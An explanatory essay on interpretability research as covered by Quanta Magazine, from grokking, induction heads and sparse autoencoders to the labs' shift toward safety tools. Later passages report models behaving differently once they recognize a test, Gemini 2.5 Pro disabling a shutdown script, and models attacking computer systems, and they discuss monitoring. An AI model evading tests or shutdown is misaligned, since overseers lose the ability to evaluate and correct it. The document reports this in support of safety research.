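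The circles are well supported, but the case for the Clock algorithm is less complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into one. They suspect that this step uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock. But a Pizza network also produces the angle of the sum, so finding that angle doesn't show how the model computed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use, and their evidence for it is weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

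Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give the rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, based on a study of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or plain memory. Each heuristic is a simple rule that a neuron applies by responding to a pattern in the numbers and slightly raising the scores of suitable answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of results between 150 and 180, while others respond to features such as an even first number. Their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

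In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the team sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy more on sums where that type's rule applied than on other sums. The researchers chose the categories themselves, so another group might divide the same neurons differently.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 3 applies a simple rule, and its activity is also a wave with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use wave-like features but think these are only part of the mechanism. The remaining disagreement is whether the pieces form one procedure, as in the Clock, or a looser collection that usually works. The models' frequent mistakes on two-digit sums fit the second view better, though a noisy Clock would also make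 them.

Neither study shows that large models grok arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined finished models, so their results concern the final mechanism and not how it arose. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through training and saw its heuristics build up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. That counts against a late switch from memorizing to calculating. But they started at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first checkpoint they examined where the model was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed a sudden change before then. Gradual growth inside the model would not rule out grokking, since Nanda's network also built its circuit gradually. To detect grokking, researchers would have to compare the model's accuracy over time on sums it had and had not seen in training.

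A third study looks at delayed generalization on a task closer to language. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), transformers learned 40,000 invented facts and then had to combine pairs of them, for example to work out when someone's wife was born. The models fitted their training data after about 100,000 steps but took about a million to combine facts they had only seen separately. When the researchers added more examples of combined facts, the models developed the same internal pathway within 300,000 steps. Even models that had grokked often failed when the second half of a question required a newly learned fact. The result suggests that a long delay can come from sparse data and need not lead to better reasoning. But the team tested only transformers that reuse the same parameters in successive layers, which ordinary language models don't do.

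### Belkin's forest

Besides his objection about size, Mikhail Belkin told Quanta Magazine that researchers also need to study the general principles that lead networks to generalize. "It's great to study the trees," he said, "but we also have to study the forest." Three months later, he and his coworkers published a study of grokking in a learner that is not a neural network.

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used a kernel machine, which answers a new question by comparing it with the training examples. It fits all of those examples exactly in a single calculation, without gradually adjusting weights. After each fit, the team measured which combinations of inputs most affected the answers, rescaled the inputs to emphasize those combinations, and fitted the machine again.

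On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. For about the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss hardly moved, then accuracy rose quickly to 100%. But the table of input effects changed steadily from the start. It developed diagonal stripes, meaning that the entry for two numbers came to depend only on their difference or their sum modulo 61. For multiplication and division, the stripes appeared only after the team reordered the numbers by exponent, as Nguyen later did.

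These striped tables break down into the same waves that the Clock uses. The team proved that, in a simplified case where the training data includes every possible pair, a kernel machine with suitable stripes carries out the Clock's calculation exactly. The team also found that neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs had not reached full accuracy after 3,000 passes, but reached it within several hundred when a random striped table transformed their inputs.

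This is good evidence that grokking does not depend on neurons, gradual training or weight decay. In this learner, the delay comes from the time it takes to find a useful way to represent the numbers. Belkin had asked for this sort of general principle, and it could apply to large models too. But Mallinar and colleagues found it in the same modular arithmetic that Belkin had called a drop in the ocean. Their measures of hidden progress, like Nanda's, work only in hindsight, so they can't yet predict when a language model will acquire a new ability.

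## Quanta's articles on the inside of language models

In April 2022, two years before the grokking article, Quanta published *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI*, by Mordechai Rorvig. It covers two papers from the AI company Anthropic that examine the inner workings of language models in a similar way. Nanda, who soon afterwards analyzed a grokked network, was an author of both papers, though the article doesn't mention him.

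Transformers normally alternate layers of attention heads with layers of neurons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues left out the neurons and kept one or two layers of heads, which made the models simple enough to analyze in detail.

### Copying a name the model has never seen

The simplest language model, a bigram model, memorizes which word most often follows each word, such as "grass" after "green". A model with one layer of attention heads can also use words from earlier in the text. Rorvig's example is "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A head has learned in training to associate the last word, "Doctor", with common surnames, so it searches the text for one and finds "Smith". The output that goes with "Smith" is also "Smith", so the head raises that word's score.

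Both steps depend on associations stored in the parameters. For "Gigamuru", a name Rorvig made up, the model has no association with "Doctor" or with any output. A human reader would notice that "Gigamuru" came after "Doctor" the first time. The single layer can't use that clue, because it compares "Doctor" with each earlier word separately, and the position of "Gigamuru" holds no information about which word came before it.

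With two layers, the model can solve the problem as follows.

1. A head in the first layer adds a note to each position about the preceding word. The position of "Gigamuru" now carries the information "after 'Doctor'".
2. At the final "Doctor", a head in the second layer searches for a position with that note and finds "Gigamuru".
3. The same head copies the word it found to the output.

The Anthropic team calls the head in the second layer an induction head. It predicts that whatever followed a word before will probably follow it again, so it works for any pair of words. The example with the made-up name is slightly simplified, because real models split unfamiliar words into familiar fragments. An induction head would copy "Gigamuru" a piece at a time.

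### Evidence from larger models

In the second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for these heads in transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its prompt to get better at a task while its parameters stay the same. They measured it by comparing how well a model predicted the 50th and 500th fragments of a text.

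In models with two or more layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training, during the same short period when induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump until the team changed the models' design so that a single layer could form induction heads. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time.

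Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not claim to explain the whole mechanism, "only that the induction heads seem to be involved". The evidence supports about that much. The article's arithmetic example is less careful. Its prompt contains the question 48 plus 76, the answer 124, and then the same question again, so an induction head can copy 124 without doing any addition. New sums need some other mechanism, such as the circles and rules of thumb that researchers later found in GPT-J and Llama.

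Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University described the change during training as a "leap in competence". Induction heads form while a model is still far from fitting its training data, and their arrival is visible in the training loss. In grokking, which the phrase could also describe, the network has already fitted its training data when it improves.

### Editing and copying activations

Quanta's April 2025 article *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains how researchers intervene in a trained model. Editing a parameter changes the model's response to every later prompt, while editing an activation changes only the current run.

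Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers temporarily subtracted an activation pattern associated with this recognition as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this edit as a partial fix, so 8% may not be the model's true rate either.

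Researchers can also record a model's activations on one prompt and insert them while it processes another. Quanta Magazine writes that this method has helped locate facts in language models, but gives no example. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it for this purpose in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), with two versions of the same prompt.

1. They gave the model "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which it answered "Seattle", and recorded its activations.
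2. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the model lost the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run many times, inserting a different part of the recorded activations each time. Activations from the middle layers, at the last fragment of the name, were especially good at bringing "Seattle" back.

The team concluded that neurons in the middle layers supply such facts. They could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing the parameters of one of these layers.

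Quanta Magazine warns that researchers can sometimes change a fact stored in a model by editing a different place from the one where it seems to be stored. The article doesn't name a study, but it very probably means *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal and colleagues. It quotes one of them, Asma Ghandeharioun of Google DeepMind, immediately afterwards. For many facts, the team compared the layers that the copying method picked out with the layers where edits worked best, and found almost no relation. If copying an activation restores an answer, the information passes through that point. But the model may still combine it with information from other layers, and a strong enough change in any of them can alter the answer.

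The article's phrase "emergent self-repair" also appears in the subtitle of *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues. When they switched off one attention layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a later layer partly compensated. The model had learned to do this without dropout, a training method that might have prepared it for missing parts.

The article's remark about many components "doing exactly the same thing" is too general to trace with confidence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small model GPT-2 used several heads that all copied "Mary". When the researchers switched these heads off, others that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead.

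Duplicate components and self-repair both make ablation harder to interpret, because removing an important component can still do little damage. The ablations on modular addition largely avoid this problem because Nanda's team made them at the end of the network, where no later layer could compensate.

### Leftovers of training

Naomi Saphra, a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, thinks her field spends too much time on finished models. In Quanta's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a September 2025 interview by Ben Brubaker, she compares a trained model to an organism that biologists can't understand without knowing its evolutionary history. Some of the model's structures may be vestigial, meaning they developed early in training and no longer do anything useful.

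Her example is an image-classifying network with neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Saphra says the network performed better when researchers prevented these seemingly essential neurons from forming during training. She is probably referring to *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, whose results were more mixed. Discouraging selective neurons raised test accuracy by over 2% in one network. In another, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without changing accuracy, but nearly eliminating it lowered accuracy by about 2%.

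Brubaker objected that researchers already edit activations to find causes, and asked why that isn't enough. Saphra replied that switching off a neuron might make a model worse at French only because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts. The experiment shows that the model's performance in French depends on the neuron in some way, but not that the neuron specializes in French.

Saphra would also check whether a structure and an ability appear together during training. In a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words, her team saw an internal structure develop just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar. This seems to be the work in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023). Timing alone can't rule out a common cause, but that team also suppressed the structure during training, and the model then failed to acquire the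 grammar normally. The best support for her approach therefore also comes from interventions, in this case made during training.

Saphra also trains many copies of a model from different random starting values and checks whether structure and behaviour vary together. This is hard to do with commercial models. She told Quanta that companies rarely release versions saved partway through training, and even more rarely release more than one training run. Small grokking networks don't have this limitation, which is one reason they remain useful. The memorized answers in Nanda's network were, for a while, the kind of leftover Saphra describes.

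### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

A neuron in an early image network became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if "cat" is the activations (1, 0), "car" is (−0.5, 0.866) and "tree" is (−0.5, −0.866), which are three directions 120° apart. The first neuron takes part in all three. If only "cat" is present, the activations score 1 against the cat direction and −0.5 against the other two. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only "cat". If "cat" and "car" are both present, each scores only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement works as long as few concepts are active at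 once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to recover the separate concepts. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list of nonnegative feature strengths f, then rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty, λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …), which pushes most strengths to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. For the activations (1, 0), the ideal result is a single active feature, "cat". Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

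The 2025 explainer's only mention of this area is a general remark that researchers have learned something about how models represent concepts. Quanta returned to internal representations in 2026. Its *Large language models* topic page lists a January article on whether different AI models, including image and text models, are converging on similar ways to represent the world.

In November, Quanta Magazine published Brubaker's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), which describes another use of activation editing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a model and asked the model about its internal state. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept, but that the ability was "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

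Brubaker writes that this "looked a lot like introspection". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found a more limited ability. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence if the model would often guess the inserted concept anyway.

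### From full explanations to practical tools

Quanta's 2024 and 2025 articles both end with researchers who expect to make progress. "We need to learn to think how a neural network thinks," Nanda says at the end of the grokking article. In the 2025 explainer, Wattenberg says the field is "well ahead of where we were five years ago". Both men knew the difficulties well, having co-written, with Lindsey and many others, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review published that January.

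Nanda soon became more pessimistic about the field's largest goal. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, on the forum Tildes, quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He did not expect researchers to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it is safe, but he thought partial understanding had already been useful.

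In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now start from a practical problem and try the simplest method first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, they read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it complied every time, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

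Sparse autoencoders were part of the reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly making them reconstruct activations more accurately from few features, and later decided that this work had revealed little about how useful they were. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was largely false. The method was still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

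In the same post, Nanda and his co-authors are wary of toy models because the models' quirks may not carry over to the most advanced systems. They still see room for good projects on toy models but expect a stronger justification. Nanda had thus come close to the caution that Belkin expressed in the grokking article.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that AI systems are too complex to be reduced to neat mechanisms, and he commented under the DeepMind post that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, objected there to the new approach, arguing that major discoveries often come from curiosity, without a plan for how they will be useful. Nanda's team conceded that he might be right and said that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work.

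Researchers may also have retreated from full explanation too early. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in the early image network. He blames design flaws and weak tools, and reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup that has held talks with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

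His colleagues then studied a language model with 35 billion parameters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This was a fairly easy test, because the comparison was with random text. Some neurons had several unrelated roles. The results make individual neurons look more promising than the field had assumed, but describing each neuron is still far from explaining how billions of parameters produce an answer.

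Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. It had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss something important. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to know why.

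One of the team's newer tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a passage of text in place of the list of features. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model had apparently recognized a test without saying so.

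The training rewards a description for allowing an accurate reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward it for being true or even readable, so the team checked its main findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
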